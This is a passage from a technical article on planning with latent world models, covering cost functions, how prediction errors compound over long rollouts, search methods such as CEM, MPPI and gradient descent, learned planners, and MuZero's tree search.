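| Reacher | 81% | 100% |
| Cube | 35% | 51% |
| Push-T | 13% | 28% |

They then repeated the far trials on 100 pairs, replacing the predictor with the simulator so that every imagined outcome was correct. On Cube, this raised success from 50 to 74 per cent with the shortest-path cost, but only from 31 to 38 per cent with plain latent distance. On TwoRoom, perfect prediction did not help with plain latent distance, and success went from 24 to 19 per cent.

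Success on Push-T was still only 36 per cent, even with perfect prediction and the better cost. You and colleagues suspect that contact is the problem. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but raising the gripper lifts the cube only in the second case. Li and colleagues found a similar limit on Push-T. Even a cost trained on the true positions of the disk and block, combined with plain latent distance, raised success only from 40.0 to 52.7 per cent for goals 50 steps ahead and from 16.0 to 22.0 per cent for goals 75 steps ahead.

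Other researchers also replace the cost without changing the model. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) does this for a model built on a frozen image encoder. A learned value function can also replace the cost. With one, most of the search methods in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* solved nearly every TwoRoom trial with goals 25 steps ahead.

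### How prediction errors grow with the horizon

The other remedy for a misleading cost is a longer rollout, but that gives prediction errors more room to grow. The bound from Terver and colleagues limits this growth, and it follows from one inequality. Write e for the largest one-step error (δ earlier), L for the largest magnification factor (Λ earlier), and E_t for the distance between the imagined state ẑ_t and the real state z_t after the same actions. The next error has two parts, one from starting in the wrong place and one from the new prediction:

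E_{t+1} = ‖P(ẑ_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖ ≤ ‖P(ẑ_t, a_t) − P(z_t, a_t)‖ + ‖P(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖ ≤ L·E_t + e.

The rollout starts from a real observation, so E₀ = 0. Applying the inequality H times gives

E_H ≤ e(1 + L + … + L^{H−1}) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1), for L ≠ 1.

With e = 0.01 and L = 1.2, the error bound grows about 25-fold, from 0.07 after 5 steps to 1.87 after 20.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this result that also covers environments with random outcomes. In their version, L can be the smaller of the model's and the real environment's magnification factors. The bound is exact in some simple cases, such as when a quantity grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step and the model multiplies by 1.2 but adds 0.01 too much.

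Error in real rollouts can grow much more slowly than this worst case. On TwoRoom, Singh measured the corrected model's error as a fraction of the error from assuming that nothing moves. It was 0.066 after one predictor step, 0.090 after 5, 0.152 after 10 and 0.189 after 15. That is less than a threefold increase over 15 steps, whereas the bound with L = 1.2 allows a 72-fold one. These ratios slightly understate the growth in the model's error, because the error of the nothing-moves guess also grows as the dot travels. But the planner looked only 5 predictor steps ahead, and compounding error cannot explain most of its failures.

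In other systems, compounding error has been a serious obstacle. Talvitie (2014), in *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts*, addressed it by adding the model's own outputs to its training inputs, much as a rollout loss does. In several examples, this made planning work when it had failed badly with models trained only on real data.

The other common response is to keep rollouts short. This also limits *model exploitation*, in which a planner or policy chooses actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this risk grows as a system plans more inside a flawed model.

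*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) argues for short rollouts when training a policy on imagined experience. Its system starts many short rollouts from states the agent has visited, instead of a few long ones from the beginning of the task. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, and one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results even though the model was accurate enough to produce them, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged robot, the system needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance a leading model-free method reached in 3 million.

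Their theory supports short rollouts less directly. Their first bound on the policy's performance was best at a rollout length of zero, which means not using the model. They had to replace a worst-case assumption with an estimate of how well the model generalizes to new policies before the bound was best at a short, nonzero length.

The result also doesn't transfer directly to planning with a goal image. Janner and colleagues' system learns a value function, which estimates the rewards that come after the rollout ends, so even one imagined step can be useful. A planner that uses plain latent distance has no such estimate. If its rollouts end far from the goal, it has to rely on that distance to judge which end state is best to continue from.

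### How far ahead a planner can rank actions

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured when this works. They trained predictors on five frozen image and video encoders and tested them mainly on Meta-World, the set of simulated tabletop tasks. They distinguish K, the number of steps the model imagines, from L, the number of steps to the target. L has a different meaning in the error bound.

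At a chosen moment in a successful demonstration, they take the expert's next K steps and 100 random action sequences of the same length. The target is the frame that the expert reached L steps later. The model rolls out all 101 sequences and gives each the score

J = min over k = 1, …, K of [1 − cos(ẑ_{t+k}, z_{t+L})],

where cos is the cosine similarity between two latent states. A low score means that the imagined path came close to the target at some point. The *expert percentile* is the percentage of random sequences that score better than the expert's. Zero is perfect, and 50 is what chance would give. The *plannable range* is the largest tested L for which the average expert percentile is at most 10.

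With K = 5, the plannable range was between 5 and 10 steps, depending on the encoder, but expert demonstrations of the 16 main tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Increasing the predictor's size 81-fold, from 3.75 million to 305.5 million parameters, improved its predictions but left the range at 10. Training on five-step rollouts instead of single steps extended the range from 5 to 10 for the encoder V-JEPA 2.1, but rollouts of up to 20 steps extended it no further.

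Imagining further ahead during planning did extend it. The table gives the expert percentile for V-JEPA 2.1 with a predictor trained on five-step rollouts, averaged over four door and drawer tasks.

| Steps imagined (K) | Target 5 steps away | Target 10 steps away | Target 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The scores were perfect partly because the test was easy, since random actions rarely accomplish anything. When the alternatives were moderately altered versions of the expert's own actions, the percentile with K and L both at 20 was 12.3, just outside the threshold. The measure is still useful in practice, because the range correctly predicted in seven of eight further tasks whether the planner would nearly always succeed or mostly fail.

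To find out whether prediction errors caused the short range, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator. They scored each sequence by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from their target positions, so the test involved no encoder or predictor. With K = 5, the simulator-based planner succeeded 92 per cent of the time for targets 5 steps ahead and 41 per cent for targets 20 steps ahead, compared with 76 and 40 per cent for the learned model. Perfect prediction therefore raised success by about 16 percentage points at 5 steps but only about 1 point at 20, although the two planners also used different scores.

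They then ran complete tasks with the V-JEPA 2.1 model, with 320 trials per setting. The planner either saw only the first image and then relied on its own predictions, or it observed the result of each step and replanned.

| New observations | Steps imagined | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Image of the finished task | 23% |
| None | 30 | Image of the finished task | 36% |
| After every step | 5 | Image of the finished task | 30% |
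| After every step | 30, with fewer candidates | Image of the finished task | 47% |
| After every step | 30 | Image of the finished task | 52% |
| After every step | 5 | Expert's frame 5 steps ahead | 76% |

Feedback alone added only 7 points to the five-step planner. The planner with fewer candidates used about the same computation as the five-step planner, so its 17-point gain came from looking further ahead. The planner in the last row had a large advantage because its subgoals came from an expert solving the same trial, whereas hierarchical planners have to produce their own. The learned dynamics still mattered, since in a related test an untrained predictor with the same kind of subgoals succeeded in 0.8 per cent of trials.

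A world model can also rank actions that another system proposes. Alrasheed and colleagues used π₀, a vision-language-action model that maps camera images and a written instruction directly to robot actions, to propose eight action sequences at each step. The world model predicted five steps of each, and the robot carried out the first step of the sequence predicted to come closest to a subgoal. Success on the 16 tasks rose from 65 to 77 per cent and did not fall on any task. On variants of familiar tasks it rose from 25 to 49 per cent. On tasks with new objects or movements it rose only from 2.5 to 6.2 per cent, because ranking can't help when all eight proposals are bad. The expert subgoals gave the combined system information that π₀ lacked, but they don't explain the gain by themselves, since an untrained predictor with the same subgoals did worse than π₀ alone.

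These results and the TwoRoom results differ on how strict the limit is. Singh's planner also imagined 5 predictor steps toward goals 20 predictor steps away, and changing the cost raised its success from 26 to 98 per cent. A planner can therefore reach a target beyond its rollout if the cost measures progress toward that target. Alrasheed and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but on Meta-World their learned scoring networks did no better than cosine distance. The evidence that a better cost can replace a longer rollout is strong for moving through rooms and weaker for handling objects. Alrasheed and colleagues' planning results also come from one simulated arm and mostly from one training seed. Tests on recordings of real robots showed the same decline with distance, but they covered only the ranking of actions, not control.

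### Choosing a cost and a horizon

A developer can check a cost function before planning by encoding pairs of recorded frames and plotting the cost against the number of steps between them. If plain latent distance keeps rising over the range the task requires, it is probably adequate. For Push-T goals 25 steps ahead, it gave You and colleagues 91 per cent success, and their shortest-path cost added less than one percentage point.

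If the curve flattens early, a temporal or shortest-path cost is the better choice, as long as the recordings cover the places a route must pass through. A temporal cost should be trained on both real and imagined states, with pairs as far apart as the goals will be. When the predictor drifts badly, a simple formula for position may be safer than a neural network. For tasks with contact, Li and colleagues recommend adding the learned cost to latent distance instead of replacing it, because latent distance still carries useful local information.

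The horizon should reach the target if the predictor stays accurate for that long and there is enough computing time. With fixed computation, the planner can compare fewer candidates when rollouts are longer. In a test on eight tasks with targets 20 steps ahead, Alrasheed and colleagues lengthened the rollouts from 5 steps to 20 and used a quarter as many candidates. Average success rose from 17 to 29 per cent, but success at opening a drawer fell from 100 to 75 per cent. If the rollout can't reach the target, the planner needs a nearer target or a cost function that measures progress.

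The way a planner fails often indicates which choice was wrong.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system finishes farther from the goal than it started | The cost stops rising with distance | 26 of 37 failures on far goals in Singh's corrected model |
| All candidates get similar scores | The target lies beyond the rollout | The gap between the best and average score fell from 40% of the average to 7% as the target moved from 5 to 20 steps away (Alrasheed and colleagues) |
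| A larger search barely helps | The cost or horizon is wrong | 1,000 candidates and 20 search rounds reached 2.5% of goals on TwoRoom (Li and colleagues) |
| Success rises sharply when the simulator replaces the predictor | Prediction errors are the main limit | Cube with the shortest-path cost, from 50% to 74% (You and colleagues) |
| A learned cost is accurate on recordings but not in planning | It never saw imagined states in training | Average error 74% higher on imagined states with the original weights (Singh) |

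Giving the system more time is another easy test. When Singh raised the limit on far TwoRoom trials from 50 to 150 steps, the earlier reproduction's success rate rose from 54 to 80 per cent, so running out of time had caused many of its failures. The corrected model's success rate rose only from 20 to 26 per cent, because it was usually heading the wrong way.

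## Searching for a good sequence of actions

A planner can choose only among the action sequences that its search generates. Most of the planners described so far search with the cross-entropy method (CEM). The main alternatives are path-integral sampling and gradient descent.

### The cross-entropy method

In the usual LeWorldModel setup, a plan covers 5 predictor steps of 5 actions each. Each Push-T action has two components, so a plan is a list of 50 numbers. CEM searches for a good plan as follows.

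1. Give each of the 50 numbers a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw 300 plans from these distributions.
3. Roll each plan forward through the predictor for 5 steps and compute the cost of its final latent state.
4. Keep the 30 plans with the lowest cost, the *elites*.
5. Replace the means and variances with those of the elites.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been 30 rounds.
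7. Return the final means as the plan.

Each search for a plan takes 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 predictor calls. A graphics processor can handle the 300 candidate plans in a round in parallel, but the rounds have to run one after another. Maes and colleagues used 30 rounds on Push-T but only 10 on the other tasks, where each search took 15,000 calls. In contrast, You and colleagues used 30 rounds on every task.

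CEM needs only a cost for each plan, so it works with any predictor and any cost function. It isn't guaranteed to find the best plan, and it becomes harder to use as the number of action components grows. Averaging the elites can also produce a bad plan when the good plans fall into two groups. For example, if half the elites pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs into it. Later rounds usually settle on one side, but not necessarily the better one.

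### Weighting every sample

*Model predictive path integral* control, or MPPI, also samples plans around a current one, but every sample contributes to the update. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015) developed it to run many samples in parallel on a graphics processor. As *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (2025) writes it, a plan with cost Jₙ gets the weight

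wₙ = exp(−(Jₙ − J_min)/λ) / Σₘ exp(−(Jₘ − J_min)/λ),

where J_min is the lowest cost in the sample. The new plan is the weighted average of all the samples. The *temperature* λ controls how much the best plan dominates. The three plans from the earlier cart example, with costs of 25, 1 and 4, show the effect:

| Update | New pushes | End position (goal at 10) |
|---|---|---|
| CEM, keeping the best two plans | 5.0, 5.5 | 10.5 |
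| MPPI, λ = 1 | 4.1, 5.0 | 9.1 |
| MPPI, λ = 10 | 4.7, 5.3 | 10.0 |

With λ = 1, plan B gets 95 per cent of the weight, so the result is close to plan B. With λ = 10, the weights are 5, 55 and 40 per cent.

*A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) argues that soft weights explore better than CEM's sharp cut-off, although its own planner combines the two by weighting only the elites. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017) adds some samples centred on zero instead of on the current plan, so that the controller can recover when a disturbance makes that plan useless.

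The drawback is that the right temperature λ depends on the scale of the costs. Doubling every cost has the same effect on the weights as halving λ, so a value that works for one world model may not work for another.

### Following the gradient

CEM and MPPI don't use the fact that the predictor is a neural network, which makes it possible to calculate how the cost changes with each action. Gradient descent uses these derivatives to improve a plan directly:

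a ← a − η ∇J(a),

where η is the step size. For two pushes of the cart, J = (a₀ + a₁ − 10)², and the derivative with respect to either push is 2(a₀ + a₁ − 10). Plan A, with pushes of 2 and 3, has derivatives of −10. With η = 0.25, one update adds 2.5 to each push and gives (4.5, 5.5), which ends exactly on the goal.

A single gradient gives a direction for every number in the plan at once, which matters more as plans get larger. *Dream-MPC* (2026) makes this case against sampling, which it describes as highly inefficient or even intractable in high-dimensional spaces. But a learned cost surface has many dips, and gradient descent tends to stop in a nearby one. The gradient for the first action also passes through every later prediction:

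∂J/∂a₀ = ∂J/∂ẑ_H · ∂ẑ_H/∂ẑ_{H−1} ⋯ ∂ẑ₂/∂ẑ₁ · ∂ẑ₁/∂a₀.

Over a long horizon this product can become extremely large or vanish, much as prediction errors can grow or shrink from step to step.

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) avoids the long product by optimizing the intermediate states along with the actions. In outline, it minimizes the distance to the goal plus a penalty on ‖P(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖² at each step, where each s is a "virtual state" that the planner can adjust freely. Each penalty involves only one prediction, so the planner can compute them all in parallel. It also adds noise to the states to escape poor local solutions. The paper also tests CEM on a long-range version of Push-T, where CEM's success rate fell from 61.4 per cent at the shortest of five horizons to 2.8 per cent at the longest.

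Virtual states work only if the model's one-step predictions are good. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) tested two planners that optimize virtual states, LatCo and GRASP, on Fast-LeWM, a model that predicts the result of a whole action sequence directly. The planners had to use the model one step at a time, and the optimized states drifted far from its real rollouts. With LatCo, success dropped sharply on Push-T and Reacher. CEM avoided the problem because it could use the model's direct predictions for whole sequences.

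Armin Sommer and Jannik Schilling compared the three basic methods on LeWorldModel in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*. Each cell lists the success rate with plain latent distance as the cost, then the rate with a learned value function.

| Search | Rollouts per plan | TwoRoom, 25 steps | TwoRoom, 100 steps | Reacher, 25 steps | Cube, 25 steps | Cube, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
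| CEM | 9,000 | 84 / 100 | 13 / 73 | 80 / 63 | 74 / 80 | 58 / 78 |
| MPPI | 9,000 | 71 / 95 | 20 / 68 | 69 / 70 | 57 / 67 | 46 / 58 |
| Gradient descent | 3,000 | 95 / 96 | 24 / 68 | 66 / 72 | 74 / 77 | 57 / 71 |

Gradient descent did about as well as CEM overall with a third of the rollouts, although each rollout also needed a backward pass. The Cube success rates are misleadingly high because an arm that never moved succeeded in 56 per cent of the 25-step trials and 45 per cent of the 100-step trials. MPPI with latent distance therefore achieved almost nothing there, possibly because Sommer and Schilling fixed its temperature at 0.5 throughout. Changing the cost usually made more difference than changing the search. With CEM on Reacher, however, the value function lowered success by 17 points.

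### Why a search can miss good plans

If a system has three choices at each of 20 steps, there are 3²⁰ possible sequences, or about 3.5 billion. At 9,000 rollouts per second, roughly LeWorldModel's speed, trying them all would take four and a half days. Each extra step triples the number of sequences. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* cites this exponential growth as one obstacle to planning far ahead.

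A search doesn't need to try every sequence if many of them succeed. If a fraction p succeeds, the chance that N random samples include at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 1/10,000, the chance of including at least one success is about 3 per cent for 300 samples and 59 per cent for 9,000. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 30,000 samples. If the task has two stages, such as grasping an object and then placing it, and a random sequence has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing each, then p is 1 in 100 million. The chance of a success among 9,000 samples is then 0.009 per cent.

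CEM can do better than these odds when the cost falls gradually as plans get closer to success, because each round's elites move the next round's samples in that direction. If every failed plan has the same cost, the choice of elites is arbitrary. If the cost is misleading, CEM narrows its distributions around the wrong plans and soon samples almost nothing else.

### Planning with perfect predictions

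In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether CEM still fails when the predictions are right. They replaced LeWorldModel's predictor with the simulator and kept the encoder, the latent-distance cost and the usual CEM budget. They ran 600 episodes on each of two tasks.

| Planner | TwoRoom | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| CEM with the learned predictor | 87.7% | 66.2% |
| CEM with true dynamics | 85.5% | 76.8% |
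| IMWM, with the learned predictor and help from demonstrations | 99.2% | 94.7% |

Perfect prediction didn't help on TwoRoom, and on Cube it closed about a third of the gap to IMWM. Gao and colleagues found that in 86 of 87 failures on TwoRoom and 127 of 139 on Cube, none of the 300 candidates reached the goal at either planning point. When successful candidates were present, latent distance ranked one of them first 99.6 per cent of the time on TwoRoom and 95.6 per cent on Cube. They conclude that the cost is good enough to pick out good plans, but the search fails to produce them.

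They also prove a limit on what any such search can do. Suppose a plan consists of m numbers between 0 and 1, and it succeeds only if it lies within a distance ε of one hidden target plan. The cost is zero for a successful plan and some fixed positive value for every other plan. Until the search hits the target region, every answer it receives is the same, so the answers can't guide it. Each guess covers a ball of volume at most c_m ε^m, where c_m is the volume of a unit ball in m dimensions. With n rollouts and one final answer, and a target placed at random,

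P(success) ≤ (n + 1) c_m ε^m.

For n = 9,000 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 47 per cent when a plan has 5 numbers and about 0.0002 per cent when it has 10. The bound does not depend on the predictor's accuracy, so a better model cannot raise it. However, this is a worst case. Latent distance usually gives some indication of which failed plans came closer, and most tasks have many successful plans instead of one small region of them.

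The experiment firmly supports the claim that better prediction alone would not have fixed this planner, which agrees with You and colleagues' simulator tests, where perfect prediction barely helped a planner that used plain latent distance. The evidence that the search was at fault, rather than the cost, is weaker. In CEM, the cost determines where every round after the first takes its samples, so a bad cost can produce a population with no successful candidates. When successful candidates were present, they made up about 93 to 95 per cent of the population. This suggests that Gao and colleagues recorded populations after CEM had narrowed its search, too late to see whether earlier rounds had contained good plans. Sommer and Schilling's results also suggest that the cost can be at fault. When they changed only the cost, their CEM planner went from 84 to 100 per cent on TwoRoom with the same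 number of samples.

### What demonstrations add

IMWM stands for "intuition model plus world model". The intuition model is a scorer that takes a start image, a goal image and a run of actions, and estimates how well the actions fit that start and goal. Gao and colleagues trained it on batches of demonstrations. For demonstration i in a batch, the loss is

−log [exp(D_ii) / Σⱼ exp(D_ij)],

where D_ij is the score for the start and goal of demonstration i with the actions of demonstration j. The loss is low when each start and goal gets its highest score with its own actions.

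The planner uses demonstrations in two ways. It finds the stored example, out of 3,000, with the most similar start and goal, and centres the first round of CEM on that example's actions instead of on zero. It also adds the scorer's output to the latent-distance cost. An automatic check sets the scorer's weight before planning, and on Reacher it switches off both aids. The table shows the effect of each aid separately.

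| First round centred on | Cost | TwoRoom | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Latent distance | 87.7% | 83.2% | 89.8% | 66.2% |
| Zero | Latent distance and scorer | 98.8% | aids off | 92.3% | 76.8% |
| Retrieved actions | Latent distance | 98.2% | 64.8% | 91.5% | 88.3% |
| Retrieved actions | Scorer | 98.3% | 53.2% | 60.0% | 83.8% |
| Retrieved actions | Latent distance and scorer | 99.2% | aids off | 92.7% | 94.7% |

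On Cube, retrieval accounts for most of the improvement, and the scorer adds about 6 points. On TwoRoom, either one alone gives nearly all of the improvement. Retrieval made results on Reacher much worse, so a demonstration can also start the search in the wrong place.

The world model remained essential for handling objects, and without it success fell by 33 points on Push-T and 11 on Cube. When Gao and colleagues replaced the five-step rollout with a one-step estimate, success dropped by 68 points on Push-T and 25 on Cube. Better probability estimates did not lead to better plans. A version that also predicted its own uncertainty fitted held-out demonstrations better, but it did worse than the original in 14 of 27 comparisons and better in only 6.

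More rounds did not make up for the missing guidance. Doubling them from 30 to 60 raised ordinary CEM from 66 to 68 per cent in one Cube setting and left it at 90 per cent in one TwoRoom setting. Each round still used 300 candidates, so these results don't show how much using more candidates would help.

Gao and colleagues limit their diagnosis to these two tasks, this cost function and this budget. They left Push-T out of the true-dynamics test because restoring the simulator's state disturbed its contact physics, and Reacher because ordinary CEM was already competitive with IMWM there. All four tasks come from one family of benchmarks, and none involves a real robot. The method needs successful demonstrations, and the researchers set the thresholds of its automatic check by hand, using some of the same settings that appear in the main results.

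### Learning to search

A planner can also sample something other than individual actions. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) searches over learned codes, each of which stands for a run of actions, so it has fewer implausible movements to rule out. With all planners using 9,000 rollouts per decision, the codes raised success, averaged over goal distances, in 15 of 16 combinations of task and search method. On TwoRoom, the gap between the best and worst search methods shrank from 40 points to 17. Refinement matters less when the first samples are already good. With goals 80 steps away, picking the best of the initial samples, with no further rounds, was the best method or close to it on TwoRoom, Reacher and Cube.

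Sommer and Schilling's RP1 instead learns how to improve a plan. It starts with a plan of zeros and applies the update

a_{k+1} = a_k + f(a_k, v_k, g_k)

eight times. Here v_k is a learned estimate of the remaining distance to the goal from the imagined end state, g_k is its gradient with respect to the actions, and f is a small neural network. Ordinary gradient descent would always use −ηg_k in place of f. RP1 can learn when to follow the gradient and when to ignore it. The network receives neither the current state nor the goal directly, so it can't simply memorize which actions suit which situation. During training, the world model stays fixed, and f learns to produce plans with low estimated distances.

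RP1 uses 9 rollouts per decision, compared with CEM's 9,000. On LeWorldModel, it succeeded in 100 per cent of TwoRoom trials at 25 steps and 99.3 per cent at 100 steps, 95.3 per cent on Reacher, and 92.7 and 85.3 per cent on Cube. CEM with the same value function reached 80 and 78 per cent on Cube, so the value function doesn't explain all of RP1's gain. The speedup is smaller than the reduction in rollouts because a graphics processor can run CEM's candidates in parallel. RP1 was 13 times faster than CEM for one planner and 67 times faster when 50 planners shared a processor.

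To achieve these gains, RP1 must be retrained for each world model and goal distance. Sommer and Schilling also ran 43,200 simulated episodes per experiment to choose a trained version, while the conventional planners used budgets from earlier work. Some of RP1's failures on Cube came from plans that relied on grasps the world model wrongly predicted would succeed.

Generative planners propose complete paths. *LeFlow* (Huang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026) trains one on top of a fixed LeWorldModel. This planner works in four stages.

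1. A generative network takes the current and goal latent states and produces 64 possible paths of latent states between them.
2. A second network works out the actions for each step of each path.
3. The world model rolls those actions forward from the current state.
4. The planner chooses the sequence whose predicted end state is closest to the goal.

The generative network is a *rectified flow*, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data along straight lines. For noise u₀ and a recorded path u₁, the network is trained to predict the direction u₁ − u₀ from the point (1 − τ)u₀ + τu₁, where τ is a random number between 0 and 1. To generate a path, it starts from noise and takes 16 small steps, each in the direction it predicts. Checking 64 sequences of 5 predictor steps each takes 320 predictor calls, compared with 45,000 for CEM.

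| Task | CEM success | LeFlow success | CEM time | LeFlow time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 82.0% | 100.0% | 225 s | 16 s |
| Push-T | 89.3% | 95.2% | 199 s | 17 s |
| Reacher | 68.0% | 86.8% | 326 s | 28 s |
| Cube | 73.3% | 100.0% | 225 s | 50 s |

The times are for a full evaluation of 50 episodes, including the simulator's running time. LeFlow did equally well on episodes that Huang and colleagues had kept out of its training data. They describe the goal in TwoRoom as 100 steps away, but the comparison there may be for nearer goals, because CEM's 82 per cent is close to the result Sommer and Schilling got at 25 steps and far from the 13 per cent they got at 100. Huang and colleagues say that LeFlow works only over a fixed, short horizon, because longer paths are harder to generate and let prediction errors grow larger.

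They also tested how much the final check with the world model contributes by carrying out the first generated path without comparing it with the others. Success fell from 87.5 to 77.0 per cent on Reacher and from 96.5 to 94.0 per cent on Push-T, but stayed above 99.5 per cent on TwoRoom and Cube. On those last two tasks, learning from recorded paths was enough, and comparing predicted outcomes before acting added almost nothing.

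*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) replaces the search with a trained network, GC-IDM. On the same four tasks, GC-IDM had a higher success rate than CEM, iCEM (a CEM variant that reuses elites and makes successive actions similar), MPPI and gradient descent, all at their default settings. It was 104 to 130 times faster than CEM, but only 2.0 to 2.4 times faster than gradient descent. The paper also tested 12 CEM settings, where the largest budget was 500 times the smallest. None was both faster and more successful than GC-IDM on any task, so CEM's default budget doesn't explain the result.

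## Searching at each decision or training a policy inside the model

GC-IDM and LeFlow do part of the planning during training instead of at each decision, by learning from recordings which actions lead where. A policy can also train inside a world model. The policy acts in imagined situations, the model predicts the results, and training makes actions with good predicted results more likely. Afterwards the policy can choose actions without search.

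*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) calls training a policy inside the model *background planning* and contrasts it with *decision-time planning*, which searches anew before acting, as MPC does. With LeWorldModel's usual Push-T settings, CEM makes 45,000 predictor calls to plan 25 actions, so a task of 20,000 actions would take 36 million. A policy needs at most one pass per action, but it may do badly in situations it wasn't trained on, and a new kind of goal may require new training. Many systems combine the two, using the policy to guide the search and the search results to improve the policy.

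### How MuZero searches and learns

DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known combination. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, played Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level, but its search relied on the exact rules of each game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with three networks that MuZero trains together:

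- The *representation network* turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a hidden state: s = h(observations).
- The *dynamics network* takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state: (r, s′) = g(s, a).
- The *prediction network* outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward: (p, v) = f(s).

The first two correspond to the encoder and predictor of a latent world model. The third provides a policy and a value function.

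MuZero uses them in a *Monte Carlo tree search*. The current state is the root of a tree, and each branch is an action. One *simulation* extends the tree by one state.

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search repeatedly follows the action with the highest value of

   Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average return found so far after taking action a, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the policy's probability for that action, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. In searches of the size MuZero uses, c stays close to 1.25.
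2. **Expansion.** When the search reaches an action it hasn't tried, the dynamics network computes the new state and reward, and the prediction network computes the new state's policy and value.
3. **Backup.** The search adds up the predicted rewards and the new value, and updates Q and N for every action on the path.

For example, suppose the search has run 16 simulations on a position with three moves.

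| Move | Q | P | N | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The next simulation follows B, although A has the better average, because the search has visited B less often. If B's average stays the same, the search returns to A after two more visits to B. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. MuZero then picks an action at random, with probabilities that depend on the visit counts. In the example, counts of 10, 5 and 1 would give probabilities of 62.5, 31.3 and 6.3 per cent. The policy network had given 50, 40 and 10 per cent, so the search has shifted probability towards the move with the best predicted results.

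These improved probabilities become training data. MuZero takes a segment of a real game, runs its model forward for five steps with the actions it actually took, and minimizes

loss = Σₖ [reward error + value error + policy error],

summed over the steps, plus a small penalty on large weights. The target for the reward is the reward that MuZero received, and the target for the policy is the set of probabilities from the search. The value target in board games is the final result. In Atari, it is the next n real rewards plus the search's own estimate of what follows. A better policy makes the next search more efficient, and that search in turn produces better targets.

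MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero in Go without being given the rules. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 per cent of a human tester's, compared with 1,921 per cent for R2D2, the best earlier system, which used no world model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists three later variants: Stochastic MuZero for games of chance such as backgammon, Sampled MuZero for large or continuous sets of actions, and MuZero Unplugged for learning from recordings. Another variant, EfficientZero, adds a penalty on the difference between predicted and actual latent states, much like the JEPA loss.

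### Models that are correct only about value

Nothing in MuZero's loss requires the hidden state to match the next observation or even to contain enough information to reconstruct it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain when such a model is still good enough. Value-based planning repeatedly applies the *Bellman update*, which estimates the value of a state from one step of lookahead:

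(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)],

where the policy π chooses the action A, S′ is the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a push sends a box to the left shelf, but the model predicts the right shelf. If both shelves have a value of 4, the model's update is correct although its prediction is wrong. A second value function might give the left shelf 1 and the right shelf 5, perhaps because a new task requires the box on the right. With this function, the model's update uses 5 while the real environment's uses 1, so the model is no longer value equivalent to the environment.

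Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and functions can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. For an environment with 10 states, 2 actions and known rewards, a complete transition model has 180 free numbers. Requiring agreement for 2 independent policies and 5 independent functions leaves at most 100, and requiring it for 10 functions leaves none. They also showed that when a model is too small to represent the environment fully, the usual training for accurate prediction can miss a value-equivalent model that the same network could represent.

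A planner can therefore work with a model that cannot predict images accurately. But the guarantee covers only the chosen policies and functions. A model trained on the score of one game may discard information that a different goal depends on, while a model trained to predict latent states is more likely to keep it.

### What MuZero's search contributes

Hamrick and colleagues measured the value of search in MuZero by removing it from different parts of the system. They ran the tests on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9 × 9 board. The table gives median scores on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and the full system scores 100.

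| Where MuZero uses its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, with one step of lookahead for the training targets | 46.7 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| To compute the policy's training targets | 68.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and at test time | 100 |

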